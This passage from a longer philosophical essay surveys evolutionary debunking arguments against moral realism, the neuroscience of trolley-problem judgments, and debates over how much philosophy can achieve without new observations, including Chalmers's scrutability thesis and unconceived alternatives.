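If natural selection explains why people feel that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, they may wonder whether to trust the feeling. A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified because of how people came to hold it. The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrates the idea with a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you discover that someone once slipped you this pill, and you have no other reason for the belief, you should stop being sure of it until you have looked it up, even though Napoleon did lose.

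Suppose a pill makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. It would have produced the same belief if he had won. Some philosophers suspect that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs in the same way. If people who felt bound to return favours left more children, we would feel bound to return favours whether or not we had a duty to. We could check the belief about Napoleon against historical records, but there is no obvious way to check our beliefs about our duties.

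An evolutionary origin isn't enough to discredit a belief. Natural selection also shaped human eyesight, but that doesn't give us reason to doubt that we can see an approaching bus. Anyone who wants to debunk moral beliefs on evolutionary grounds has to explain how they differ from beliefs based on sight.

### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, made the best-known attempt. Her target is realism about value, which includes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. Realists hold that slavery would be wrong even if everyone still approved of it after long reflection. Antirealists deny that any moral truth is independent in this way. Constructivists, one kind of antirealist, hold that a person has a reason to do something if they would still think so after bringing all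 their value judgments into balance with one another and with the facts.

Street's argument has five steps.

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what human beings value.
2. Realists must either deny or accept that this influence was related to the independent truths about value.
3. If it was unrelated, most of our value judgments are probably wrong, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
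4. If it was related, our ancestors must have had more offspring because they could recognize those truths. This is a scientific hypothesis, and a worse one than its rival.
5. So realists must accept either an implausible scepticism or a bad scientific explanation, and we should give up realism.

In support of the first step, Street lists some judgments that people make almost everywhere, for example that we should return kindness with kindness and that parents have special duties to their children. The opposite judgments are easy to state, such as that a kindness is a reason to harm the person who did it, but hardly anyone believes them. Animals with such values would have left few descendants.

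Street thinks that natural selection acted on simple inclinations rather than whole moral judgments, and that our reflective judgments grew out of these inclinations much later. A chimpanzee, for example, seems to feel drawn to help another that has groomed it, although it can't put this into words. Human morality would look very different if we had evolved more like lions or the intelligent bees Darwin imagined. With an evolutionary history like that of lions, men might feel called upon to kill other men's infants.

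For the third step, Street compares the realist to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by chance. A realist could reply that people have reflected on their values for thousands of years, and that this reflection can correct the course. Street answers that when we reflect on a value judgment, we can test it only against our other value judgments and the facts. If natural selection distorted nearly all the judgments we started with, we would be "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools". More reflection could make those judgments more consistent without bringing them any closer to an independent truth.

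In the fourth step, Street compares two explanations of why people think they should care for their children. On what she calls the tracking account, our ancestors thought so because it was true, and recognizing such truths helped them. On her own adaptive link account, the judgment works more like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. It connects a situation with a useful response. Parents who made this judgment looked after their children and so had more descendants, whether or not it was true.

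She gives three reasons for preferring the adaptive link account. First, it doesn't need to assume that there are independent truths about value. Second, it makes clear why the judgment was useful. An animal that fails to notice a fire gets burned, but it is hard to say what would happen to one that failed to notice a moral truth. Third, it explains more, including why people tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which many of us now think is wrong. Helping members of one's own group often meant helping relatives or people who would return the help. The tracking account can't explain this tendency unless outsiders really do deserve worse treatment.

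Antirealists can accept all of this, because they think our values match the moral truth because that truth depends on our values. On their view, breaking a leg is bad because creatures like us are against it and would still be against it after reflection, and natural selection explains why we are. We can still make mistakes, since a person's prejudice against outsiders might not survive comparison with the rest of their values. But intelligent bees who reflected just as carefully might reach different conclusions, and a constructivist would have no independent standard for calling them mistaken.

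### Could our ancestors have noticed moral facts?

Some realists defend the tracking account. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to it fail and that it is less implausible than most philosophers have assumed.

The defence is easiest for realists who think that moral facts are a kind of natural fact. If a fair rule is simply one that lets people keep cooperating to everyone's benefit, our ancestors would clearly have benefited from knowing which rules were fair. A hunting party that divided its meat by an unfair rule would soon have broken up.

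Street replies that the same problem arises when we try to establish that fairness consists in stable cooperation and not in something else. We would have to rely on our existing moral judgments, which natural selection also influenced. If the correct definition of fairness doesn't depend on our attitudes, she sees no reason why knowing it would have helped anyone to reproduce. If it does depend on them, the view is antirealist in her sense. She counts Railton's theory of a person's good as antirealist because, on that theory, what is good for someone would change if their fully informed self came to want something else.

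### Joyce's version

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, points out that Joyce thinks all our moral judgments are unjustified, whereas Street thinks our value judgments would be unjustified only if realism were true. Joyce thinks that when people call an action wrong, they mean that everyone has a reason not to do it, whatever they want. He therefore can't save moral judgments as Street does, by making their truth depend on our attitudes.

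According to *Moral Skepticism Part II* (2008), Joyce holds that our moral beliefs are unjustified, not that they are false. On this view, we should suspend judgment about them until someone finds independent evidence, just as we should about who won at Waterloo if we learned that a pill had caused our belief. The review adds that Joyce accepts the evolutionary hypothesis only provisionally, because moral thinking could turn out to be a product of culture.

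Joyce needs to show that his argument doesn't also undermine arithmetic, since natural selection presumably influenced our ability to count. He imagines someone running from three lions who sees two give up and decides it is safe to slow down. The mistake is fatal because one lion is left. Joyce concludes that we have to assume arithmetic is correct to explain why getting it right was useful, but we can explain why moral beliefs were useful without assuming that any of them are true.

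Justin Clarke-Doane disputes this contrast. The runner is in danger because a lion is still behind him, and we can state that fact without mentioning numbers. Whether or not numbers exist, natural selection would have favoured people who kept track of lions. If Clarke-Doane is right, someone who gives up moral realism for Joyce's reason may have to give up realism about numbers too.

### Is survival good?

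David Enoch accepts that natural selection didn't lead our ancestors to recognize moral truths, but argues that their values could have matched those truths anyway. Natural selection tends to produce creatures that value whatever helps them survive and reproduce. If survival is at least somewhat good, the things that help creatures survive will usually be somewhat good too, so creatures that value them will often be right. Values and moral truths could therefore match without either influencing the other, just as two bakers may raise their prices on the same day without consulting each other because the price of flour went up.

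The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes survival is good, which natural selection would have made us believe whether or not it is true. His argument therefore seems to rely on the kind of belief whose reliability is in question. Enoch's defenders answer that defending any basic source of belief involves this kind of circularity. For example, nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them.

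But our senses could have failed when we checked them against each other, whereas almost any creature could pass Enoch's test. Consider an intelligent species whose males die soon after mating. They might assume that an early death is somewhat good and use Enoch's reasoning to conclude that evolution had given them roughly the right values. Enoch could say that they are wrong and we are right, but they could make the same reply to us. He admits that his explanation leaves one coincidence, that natural selection happens to favour something good. Still, one coincidence is easier to accept than a separate one for each of our moral beliefs.

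Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that if pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, natural selection has left us with many true beliefs about value. If not, we are badly mistaken, and a realist should accept the sceptical conclusion. So the dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about. This is a good reply to the claim that realism is inconsistent with evolution, but it is less help to a realist who wants to know whether pleasure is in fact usually good and pain usually bad.

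### Reasoning that outgrew its origins

Derek Parfit suggested that natural selection may have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. People who could tell good evidence from bad would have found more food and avoided more predators. They could then have used the same ability to recognize that someone else's suffering matters as much as their own.

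William FitzPatrick develops this reply by comparing ethics with mathematics and astronomy. Nobody thinks our ancestors had more children because they understood prime numbers or the life cycle of stars. Natural selection gave people general abilities to reason, and over many generations they developed both subjects by criticizing one another's arguments. FitzPatrick thinks they may have developed ethics the same way. Someone may believe slavery is wrong because good arguments convinced them, in which case an evolutionary explanation of human sympathy wouldn't fully explain the belief.

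Street considers a version of this reply and argues that the ability to grasp independent moral truths would have to be highly specialized, and so is no more likely than the human eye to have arisen as a by-product of something else. But the ability to do astrophysics is highly specialized too, and it did arise as a by-product. Street thinks it grew out of simpler abilities to discover facts about our surroundings, and she doubts that people had any similar ability to detect moral facts.

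The disagreement therefore depends on whether moral reasoning needs a special ability. Astronomers can check their conclusions with a telescope, and mathematicians can check a proof step by step. Moral philosophers can look for inconsistencies, but removing an inconsistency doesn't tell them which of two conflicting beliefs to keep. FitzPatrick needs only to show that evolutionary biology doesn't rule out the discovery of independent truths through moral reasoning; he doesn't have to prove that such discovery is possible. A debunker who claims that natural selection explains all our moral beliefs, including those we reached by argument, goes beyond what biologists have established.

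### When an origin is a reason for doubt

Katia Vavova asks what general principle would imply that moral beliefs are unjustified because of their evolutionary origin. One candidate is that we should give up any belief unless we have an independent reason to think its source is reliable. This is too demanding, because our only evidence that our senses are reliable comes from using them. We would also have to give up our beliefs about ordinary objects and about evolution, which the argument against moral beliefs relies on.

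A more reasonable principle is that we should give up a belief if we have good reason to think it is probably mistaken. Vavova argues that evolution doesn't provide such a reason. If we may assume some moral truths, such as that pain is bad and that parents should look after their children, we find that natural selection led us towards many of them. If we may assume nothing about morality, we can't say that natural selection led us away from the moral truths, because we have no idea what they are. Similarly, an archer who shoots blindfolded at a wall can't conclude that she probably missed unless she knows something about the size of the target.

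A debunker can reply that the archer shouldn't be confident that she hit the target either. That seems right, but the debunker then needs a principle that requires us to doubt our moral beliefs without also requiring us to doubt everything our senses tell us. Vavova's argument is less of a threat to narrower debunking arguments, which let us keep most of our moral beliefs. We can use those beliefs to recognize that a particular influence, such as self-interest, has misled us.

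Clarke-Doane proposes that learning about a belief's origin can undermine it only by giving us reason to doubt one of two things: that we would not have believed the claim if it had been false, or that we could not easily have had a false belief instead. Learning that you took the pill gives you reason to doubt the first, because the pill would have made you believe that Napoleon lost even if he had won.

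The first test is hard to apply to basic moral truths because, if there are any, they seem to be necessary. If torturing people for fun is wrong, it could not have been permissible, just as 97 could not have been divisible by 3, so there is no possible situation in which the truth is different and we fail to notice. Whether our moral beliefs pass the second test depends partly on biology. If any intelligent social animal would have come to approve of returning favours, we could not easily have thought otherwise, and our belief that returning them is good passes the test if it is true. But if we might easily have evolved to be more like bees, we might easily have had false moral beliefs.

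One problem with Clarke-Doane's proposal is that a belief can apparently pass both tests and still deserve suspicion. Imagine that a gene makes everyone certain that the thousandth decimal digit of pi is 9, and that it spread only because it also protects against malaria. The digit is in fact 9, it could not have been anything else, and nobody could easily have believed otherwise. But anyone who learned about the gene ought to check the digit. A defender of the proposal might answer that a similar gene could easily have produced a false belief about some other digit.

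### The badness of pain

Realists often say that pain is the clearest example of something that is bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street answers with a second dilemma, about what pain is. Pain might be a sensation that people could, in principle, enjoy. Some patients report that after taking certain drugs they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If a drug made a patient like the sensation, it would be odd to insist that the sensation itself still gave him a reason to stop it. Alternatively, a sensation might count as pain only if the person having it is inclined to avoid it. In that case its badness depends on that person's attitude, as antirealists claim.

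Realists can accept the second description. They can hold that a sensation someone dislikes is bad for that person even if he or she sincerely believes it isn't. Its badness then depends on what the person feels, not on what the person judges. Street's definition of realism excludes this view because she counts the dislike itself as an attitude of valuing. The disagreement is therefore partly about where to draw the line between realism and antirealism.

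The case of pain also matters for attempts to debunk only some moral beliefs. In 2012 Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended the principle that everyone's good matters equally. They argued that natural selection can't explain belief in this principle, since people who acted on it would have spent their resources on strangers, and they thought people discovered it by reasoning. But the principle doesn't specify what is good for anyone. Guy Kahane replied that the belief that pain is bad is one of the easiest to debunk. Someone who gave up that belief could still believe in helping everyone equally but would no longer know what counts as helping them.

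Ben Bramble, in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2017), defends the belief that pain is bad against Kahane. Animals that hate pain already have a strong motive to avoid injury, so they would gain little by also holding this belief. Kahane could answer that the belief results from the hatred, which natural selection explains because pain warns of injury. To explain why injury is painful, Bramble suggests that animals may have hated pain from the start, before injury caused any. Those that happened, by mutation, to feel pain when injured would then have avoided injury better than the rest. If so, injury became painful through natural selection because animals already hated pain. A realist could add that they hated it because it really is bad.

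Bramble acknowledges that the hatred of pain and the painfulness of injury might have evolved together, which would debunk the belief. He thinks this unlikely, because any sensation would have served if we only had to hate it, yet pain seems to deserve our hatred in a way that other sensations don't. This is weak evidence. The patients who no longer mind their pain suggest that the sensation can occur without the hatred, and a creature that had evolved to hate some other sensation might well feel that it deserved to be hated. It is also hard to say whether the sensation or the hatred came first, because nobody has direct evidence about what the first animals to feel pain were like.

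### Moral dilemmas in a brain scanner

Singer had already tried to debunk some moral intuitions, drawing on brain-imaging experiments that used cases like these two. In the first, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and the driver can save them only by steering it onto another track, where it will kill one. Most people think the driver may do this. In the second, you are standing on a footbridge above the track and can save the five only by pushing a very large stranger in front of the trolley. Most people think you may not do this.

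Consequentialists judge actions by their results, so they tend to treat the two cases alike. Deontologists hold that some actions, such as using a person's body to stop a trolley, can be wrong even when they have the best results. In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues proposed that emotional processes produce typically deontological judgments and slower reasoning produces typically consequentialist ones.

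Berker describes two experiments that tested this. In each, nine people answered more than fifty questions in an fMRI scanner. About twenty of the questions were ordinary choices, such as which way to steer a turnip harvester. The moral dilemmas were either "personal", like the footbridge case, or "impersonal", like the driver's. The researchers classed a dilemma as personal if the action would seriously injure particular people and didn't merely redirect an existing threat. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas associated with emotion, including part of the medial prefrontal cortex, while impersonal dilemmas produced more in areas associated with reasoning and working memory.

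Greene and colleagues also predicted that people who approved of a personal harm would answer slowly, because they had to overcome an emotional reaction. Answers approving of the harm took 6.8 seconds on average and answers rejecting it took 5.0, which seemed to confirm the prediction. But some of the personal dilemmas were not really dilemmas, such as one that asked whether it was acceptable for an architect to push his unpleasant boss off a building to be rid of him.

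Suppose everyone rejects the action in the architect's case in 2 seconds, and in a harder case people take 7 seconds whichever answer they give. The average time for approving is 7 seconds and the average for rejecting is between 2 and 7, even though nobody took longer to approve an action than others took to reject it. When Greene's team later left out cases like the architect's, they found no reliable difference between the times for approving and rejecting.

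Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the 2001 data in 2009. Moore, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, report that after removing the poorly constructed items, McGuire's team found only that personal dilemmas took longer than impersonal ones. This is not what one would expect if personal dilemmas set off a fast emotional response. Moore and colleagues still defended the distinction with other data, including a cross-cultural comparison. Greene (2009), in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, replied that his dual-process theory doesn't depend on the distinction and that several later studies support it.

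Some of those studies are suggestive. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in emotion, approved of personal harms more often than other people did. Other results fit the theory less well. In 2008 Greene's team gave people a second mental task while they considered difficult dilemmas. This slowed their consequentialist answers, as the theory predicts, but didn't make those answers less common. Berker also notes that activity in the posterior cingulate, another area linked to emotion, was associated with consequentialist answers. The evidence that physical contact matters is better. In 2022 Bence Bago and colleagues repeated a later experiment of Greene's in 45 countries, and in every cultural region people were less willing to approve of a sacrifice when it required physical force, such as a push.

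### Does the neuroscience do any work?

Singer used Greene's results to argue that we should distrust our reaction to the footbridge case. For most of human history, people could kill only at close range, for example with their hands or a club, and we have inherited a strong emotional response to such violence. We have no comparable response to moving a switch, because nobody could kill that way until recently. Singer sees no moral difference between killing someone in a way that was possible a million years ago and killing them in a way that became possible only in the last two hundred years. He concludes that our reaction to the footbridge case is no evidence against consequentialism.

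Berker objects that the evidence from brain scans plays no part in the best version of this argument. It would be a mistake to reject an intuition just because it is emotional, since emotions may be a good way of noticing what matters, or just because it evolved, since natural selection also influenced the thinking behind consequentialist judgments. The better argument is that the footbridge reaction depends on whether the killing is up close and personal, and that this is morally irrelevant. But a brain scan can't show what is morally relevant, so Singer relies on an intuition about that. His argument would be just as strong if both kinds of judgment came from the same part of the brain.

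Berker also doubts that the reaction depends on closeness. In Frances Kamm's example, five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. You can push the turntable to move them out of the way, but it will crush a bystander. The harm is close and physical, yet Kamm thinks pushing is permissible. If our judgments respond to some subtler difference between the cases, that difference may be morally relevant after all. Deontologists object in turn that consequentialist judgments ignore something relevant when they treat people as containers of well-being.

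Greene circulated his first answer, *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010), as work in progress, and published a fuller defence in 2014. He accepts that scientific results lead to moral conclusions only when combined with a moral premise, but he thinks the premise can be uncontroversial. If researchers found that juries gave harsher sentences to defendants of one race, nearly everyone would agree that those sentences were suspect. The research would be essential because the jurors might sincerely deny that race had influenced them.

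Berker is right that it makes little difference where in the brain a judgment arises, but Greene is also right that we often don't know what we are responding to and need experiments to find out. The useful experiments are mostly those that change one detail of a case and record how people's answers change, which doesn't require a brain scanner.

### How much depends on discovery

People could have stated the general worry without any biology. Street makes her argument conditional on the evolutionary facts being roughly as she supposes. She adds that any good causal explanation of our values would raise the same dilemma if it didn't mention independent moral truths. According to *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, debunkers have usually relied on a story about how moral thinking could have evolved, not on evidence of how it did.

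Similar doubts are ancient. In the fifth century BC, Herodotus told a story in which the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what it would take to make them eat their dead fathers. They said nothing would. He then asked some Indians called the Callatiae, who did eat their dead, what it would take to make them burn the bodies, as Greeks did. They begged him not to mention such a thing. Any listener could have concluded that a Greek raised among the Callatiae would have felt the same horror at burning the dead.

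Someone troubled by this story could still trust the values that all peoples shared. Cicero wrote in the first century BC that we should regard the agreement of all nations as a law of nature. The theory of natural selection weakens that defence because it can explain universal agreement without assuming that the shared beliefs are true. Curry and colleagues found that people everywhere approve of loyalty to relatives and of returning favours, which we would expect if natural selection favoured such approval. Thinkers before Darwin could perhaps have imagined such an explanation, but they had little reason to believe it.

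We still don't know how strongly to believe that evolution explains our moral beliefs. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* gives reasons to doubt both hypotheses that Street and Joyce rely on. If culture produced most of our moral beliefs, a debunker would have to look at the history of each one, since people may have been persuaded of some by a good argument and had others imposed on them by a conqueror.

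To decide which beliefs to doubt, we need to know what causes them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's example is the belief that sex between consenting adult siblings is wrong. In 2003 Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides asked students how wrong they thought sex between a brother and sister was, and how long they had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex while growing up. The longer they had lived with one, the more strongly they condemned it, even though the question was about other people. This makes sense if natural selection gave people an aversion to sex with anyone they grew up with, since that person was usually a close relative.

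People wouldn't give their childhood living arrangements as a reason for condemning incest, and thinking about incest, however long, would give them no reason to suspect that those arrangements influenced their opinion. Someone who learned of this influence could still condemn incest because relatives may pressure one another or have children with inherited diseases, but would then have to decide whether those reasons apply to two adults who freely consent and can't have children.

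## Can philosophy do without new observations?

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides needed a questionnaire to connect people's opinions about incest with their childhoods. Deciding whether that connection is a good reason to give up those opinions takes philosophical argument rather than another questionnaire. Philosophers disagree about how much of their subject consists of such arguments, and so about how much they could achieve without new observations.

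### Thinking in an armchair

The American philosopher George Bealer gave one of the most confident answers. In papers from the 1980s and 1990s, he argued that philosophers can in principle answer most of the central questions of their subject without relying substantially on science, a view he called the autonomy of philosophy. He also claimed that when scientists and philosophers address the same central question, the philosophers can usually, in principle, give stronger support for their answer.

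Bealer based his account on how philosophers use examples. Suppose a man looks at a clock that shows three o'clock. It is three o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The man has a true belief and a good reason for it, yet most people judge that he doesn't know the time. Knowledge must therefore be more than a true belief held for a good reason. Nobody has to find such a clock to reach this conclusion. Bealer called these judgments intuitions, and he thought they were reliable because having mostly correct ones is part of understanding a concept. If someone's intuitions about knowledge were mostly wrong even after careful thought, Bealer would say that this person didn't fully understand our concept of knowledge.

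Chemistry seems to provide a counterexample. Many philosophers think that water could not have been anything but H₂O, and chemists discovered by experiment that it is H₂O. Bealer replied that what "water" refers to depends on something its users can't see. On a planet with a different clear, drinkable liquid in its rivers, people with exactly our experiences would use "water" for that liquid. He thought words such as "knowledge", "mind" and "goodness" don't depend on their users' surroundings in this way.

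Bealer also restricted his claim to questions about what must be true. Whether the universe has a single present is arguably not one of them, since the constant K could have been zero. Bealer could therefore leave that question to physicists. But hardly anyone before 1905 knew that it belonged to physics, so people who followed his method then would have had no warning that their intuitions about simultaneity were unreliable.

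Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a more qualified defence of armchair philosophy in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). He imagines someone who learned to judge inches and centimetres separately by sight, and never learned to convert between them. Asked whether two marks nine inches apart would be at least nineteen centimetres apart, this person can picture the marks and correctly answer yes. They measure nothing, so their knowledge looks a priori. But they can trust their answer only because years of looking at objects have trained their judgment. Williamson concludes that it is unhelpful to classify such knowledge as either a priori or a posteriori. He thinks philosophers judge imaginary cases with the same ability people use every day to work out what would happen if things were different, and he accepts that scientific results can bear on philosophical questions.

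If Williamson is right, people who deliberate without new observations still draw on past experience, even when they only imagine things. Their imagination is then likely to be reliable only for things like those they have experienced. For example, people can picture nine inches but not a light year, and they developed their intuitions about simultaneity from everyday experience over short distances.

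In 2013 Steve Clarke compared philosophers with nurses and concluded that practice is very unlikely to have made philosophers' intuitions accurate. According to Clarke, experts have developed accurate intuitions only in fields where they get clear, reliable and timely feedback. A nurse who suspects that a patient is about to have a heart attack soon finds out whether she was right, and so learns which of her suspicions to trust. Philosophers don't get such feedback, because nobody can look up what knowledge really is or what morality really requires. Bach answers this argument in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*.

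Bach replies that many of the studies behind this argument tested predictions, such as whether prisoners would break their parole. Philosophers rarely predict anything, and two people with rival theories of knowledge may expect exactly the same events. He adds that experts in some other tasks improve without much direct feedback, and that those tasks are more like philosophy. His reply weakens Clarke's argument, but we still have no direct way to check whether philosophers' intuitions become more accurate, because an outsider would need the same answers to count a philosopher's mistakes as the philosopher would need to correct them. People who deliberated for a thousand years would have the same difficulty.

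### Philosophy as part of science

The American philosopher W. V. Quine denied that any part of philosophy is safe from observation. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), he argued that we never test a belief by itself. Suppose a surveyor measures an enormous triangle and finds that its angles add up to slightly less than 180 degrees. She can blame her instruments, decide that light doesn't travel in straight lines, or give up Euclid's geometry. Her measurement counts against these beliefs only as a group, and she can keep any one of them if she changes enough of the others.

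Quine concluded that no belief, even in logic, is immune to revision. Some physicists had proposed giving up the rule that every statement is either true or false to simplify quantum mechanics. Quine saw no difference in principle between that proposal and Einstein's replacement of Newton's theory. On his view, people who deliberate without new observations can make their beliefs much more consistent, but they can never be sure that a later observation wouldn't give them a reason to start again.

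Laurence BonJour objected that the surveyor needs a standard for deciding which change is best. If the standard is one more belief that she could revise, it isn't clear what makes any revision reasonable. Quine thought that people must start with the standards they have and improve them gradually, like sailors who rebuild their ship at sea. This describes well how people reason, but it doesn't explain why their standards are any good. BonJour thinks only a priori principles could explain this. Even if he is right, such principles may be too general to answer a question about time or duty.

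In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross propose a stricter rule for metaphysics, under which a new claim deserves attention only if it would help to explain how separate scientific hypotheses fit together, at least one of which comes from fundamental physics. They complain that many metaphysicians still argue about a world of tiny objects bumping into one another, a picture that physicists abandoned long ago.

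A group that followed this rule with the records of 1800 would have had good reason to believe in a universal present, because Newton's physics included one. The rule would have kept them from ignoring the physics of their day, but it would also have made them more confident in a view that physicists no longer support. It might also have discouraged useful doubts, such as Hume's criticism of ideas that go beyond experience, which didn't help anyone unify eighteenth-century physics but which Einstein later found valuable. Ladyman and Ross could answer that Hume was criticizing metaphysics, not adding to it.

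### Everything from a complete description

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the position of every particle and all the forces acting on it, and could calculate the whole past and future. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher, developed a related idea in his 2012 book *Constructing the World*. Chalmers, in *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*, calls a sentence S "a priori scrutable" from a class of sentences C if the conditional "if C, then S" is a priori. His thesis is that every truth is scrutable in this way from a limited stock of basic truths. The stock he uses has four parts:

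- the physical facts, including the laws of physics
- the facts about what each conscious experience is like, including the laws that connect experiences with physical states
- facts that locate the reasoner, such as where they are and which time is now
- a statement that the description is complete.

The last part is necessary because a list of the things in a room doesn't imply that the room contains no tiger unless we add that the list is complete.

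Someone with such a description of Hugh's village and its surroundings would know where every atom of the bridge is and how the beams would look to anyone underneath. Chalmers thinks they could work out that the beams have rusted, even if the description never uses the word "rust". A review of his book, also titled *Constructing the World*, contrasts this with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's earlier attempt to define every meaningful term, step by step, from a single relation between experiences. Chalmers accepts that Carnap failed, but his own project doesn't need definitions. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of knowledge, yet people who hear enough about the man and the stopped clock can judge whether he knows the time.

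One might object that only someone with experience of rusty metal could recognize rust from a list of atoms. Chalmers's reply has four steps.

1. Suppose that someone needs some evidence E from their own experience to get from the complete description D to the conclusion S.
2. They can then move E into the conditional, which becomes "if D and E, then S". They don't need to have observed E, because they are only supposing it.
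3. E is itself a truth about the world, so it should follow from D.
4. So they can justify "if D, then S" without relying on any observation.

This works well when E is a fact that someone could write down, such as that iron turns reddish when it rusts. It works less well for Williamson's judge of inches and centimetres, because experience trained that person's eye without giving them a fact to add to the conditional.

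Polger points out in another review that anyone can make every truth follow from a description by adding the missing truths to it, so Chalmers's thesis is interesting only if the description is fairly small. Morality is a test of whether a small description is enough. Chalmers argues that moral truths are scrutable on every plausible theory of what morality is. Hunt (2020), in *Unscrutable Morality*, objects that Chalmers confuses the claim that moral truths follow from non-moral truths with the claim that they follow from his four-part description. For example, if an action were right because a god commanded it, moral truths might follow from facts about the god that aren't among Chalmers's basic facts. Chalmers is willing to add moral principles to the description if there is a gap. That would protect his thesis, but it would not help people who had hoped to derive those principles from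 the other facts.

### Answers with conditions

Nobody has a complete description of the world, but if Chalmers is right, people who lack some of the facts can still work out what would follow from them. They could reach conditional answers without new observations, much as Ignatowsky's derivation gives a result for each value of K. Whoever later discovered the facts would only have to pick the answer that fits them.

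The number of cases to consider can become very large. Suppose Hugh's village asks whether it should take in a group of refugees, and the answer depends on 20 independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether the well will last the summer. Each additional fact doubles the number of cases, so 20 facts produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. One person spending a minute on each, without a break, would need about two years. With 40 facts, there would be about 1.1 trillion cases, which would take the same person about two million years.

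The work is much easier if some facts are irrelevant or if there is a pattern in how they matter.

| How the 20 facts bear on the answer | Cases to consider |
|---|---|
| Every combination may need a different answer | 1,048,576 |
| Ten of the facts are irrelevant | 1,024 |
| Fifteen of the facts are irrelevant | 32 |
| They form four separate questions of five facts each | 144 |
| Only the number of "yes" answers matters | 21 |
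| Hugh takes them in order, and the first "no" settles the matter | 21 |

In the fourth row, each of the four questions has 32 cases, and there are another 16 ways to combine the four results.

Hugh first has to establish that there is such a pattern. To show case by case that one fact never matters, he would have to compare the answers with and without it for all 524,288 combinations of the other 19 facts. He could avoid this work if he were sure of a principle, such as that the refugees' accent is irrelevant to whether they should have water. But people disagree about such principles. Moral particularists, such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, argue that a fact can count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, an international survey of philosophers, 34% of those who answered a question about this accepted particularism or leaned towards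 it.

If there is a simple rule, the number of cases hardly matters. Hamilton's rule, for example, covers infinitely many combinations of relatedness, benefit and cost in one line. Without such a rule, the list can't be shortened by much. There are 2^1,048,576 ways of assigning "yes" or "no" to the million or so cases, and for nearly all of them the shortest possible description is about as long as the list itself. Moral judgments are surely more orderly than a typical assignment, but nobody knows how much more.

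Finding out the 20 facts first would be far easier, because Hugh would then have only one case to consider. But someone would have to make the observations before he finished thinking, so the deliberation would no longer be closed.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A list of conditional answers is useful only if one of its conditions turns out to hold. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that explained their evidence as well as the ones they accepted. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, and this method is reliable only if they have thought of all the serious ones.

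Stanford's examples include Darwin's theory of inheritance. In 1868 Darwin proposed that each part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and develop into the same part in the offspring. On this theory, a girl has her mother's nose because particles from her mother's nose helped to form it. But both noses might have developed from the same inherited material, passed down from earlier generations. Darwin could have thought of this without new observations, but Stanford argues that he never seriously considered it.

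Critics reply that there are now many more scientists, who compete to find one another's mistakes and so are less likely to overlook a good alternative. Stanford answers that scientists also depend on grants and their colleagues' approval, which encourages them to stay close to accepted ideas. Hugh's copies don't need grants and have plenty of time, but they share his habits of thought, so a possibility that wouldn't occur to Hugh may not occur to ten thousand of them.

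They could allow for their ignorance by adding a last entry for "none of the above", which philosophers of science call the catch-all hypothesis. It is difficult to reason with. Suppose they consider two theories, A and B, and give each a probability of 45%, which leaves 10% for everything they haven't thought of. Their records contain an observation that had a 2% chance of occurring if A is true and a 0.1% chance if B is true. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A given this observation is

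(0.45 × 0.02) / (0.45 × 0.02 + 0.45 × 0.001 + 0.10 × q)

where q is the chance of the observation if neither theory is true. If q is 0, the probability of A is 95%. If q is 1, it is only 8%. To estimate q, they would need to know something about the theories they haven't thought of.

Chalmers's thesis doesn't remove this problem, because somebody would have to give the deliberators the complete description of the world that includes the right possibility. A defender could reply that physical theories are mathematical, so people with unlimited time could go through every possible theory in order of length, as Christiano suggested, and eventually reach the right one. Someone would still have to notice what it implied about the present, and the method is less promising for facts about experience, such as what it is like to have a mental image.

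### What a simulation can show

People who can't make observations may still be able to run simulations. A simulation calculates what follows from chosen laws and starting conditions, and the results can surprise the people who wrote it. But it can't show whether the real world follows those laws, so Schurger's team also needed recordings from real people.

Calculation can lead to discoveries from old records, as it did with the orbit of Mercury. Mercury's path round the Sun is an ellipse that slowly turns. According to Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets should turn it by about 532 arcseconds a century, but astronomers measure about 575. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced a discrepancy of this kind in 1859, after calculating the orbit in detail and comparing it with records of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun, some of them from the seventeenth century. People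 in a closed deliberation with the same records could have found it too. But a simulation of Newton's laws alone would have given the same 532 arcseconds however long it ran, so nobody could have learned from it that the theory was missing something.

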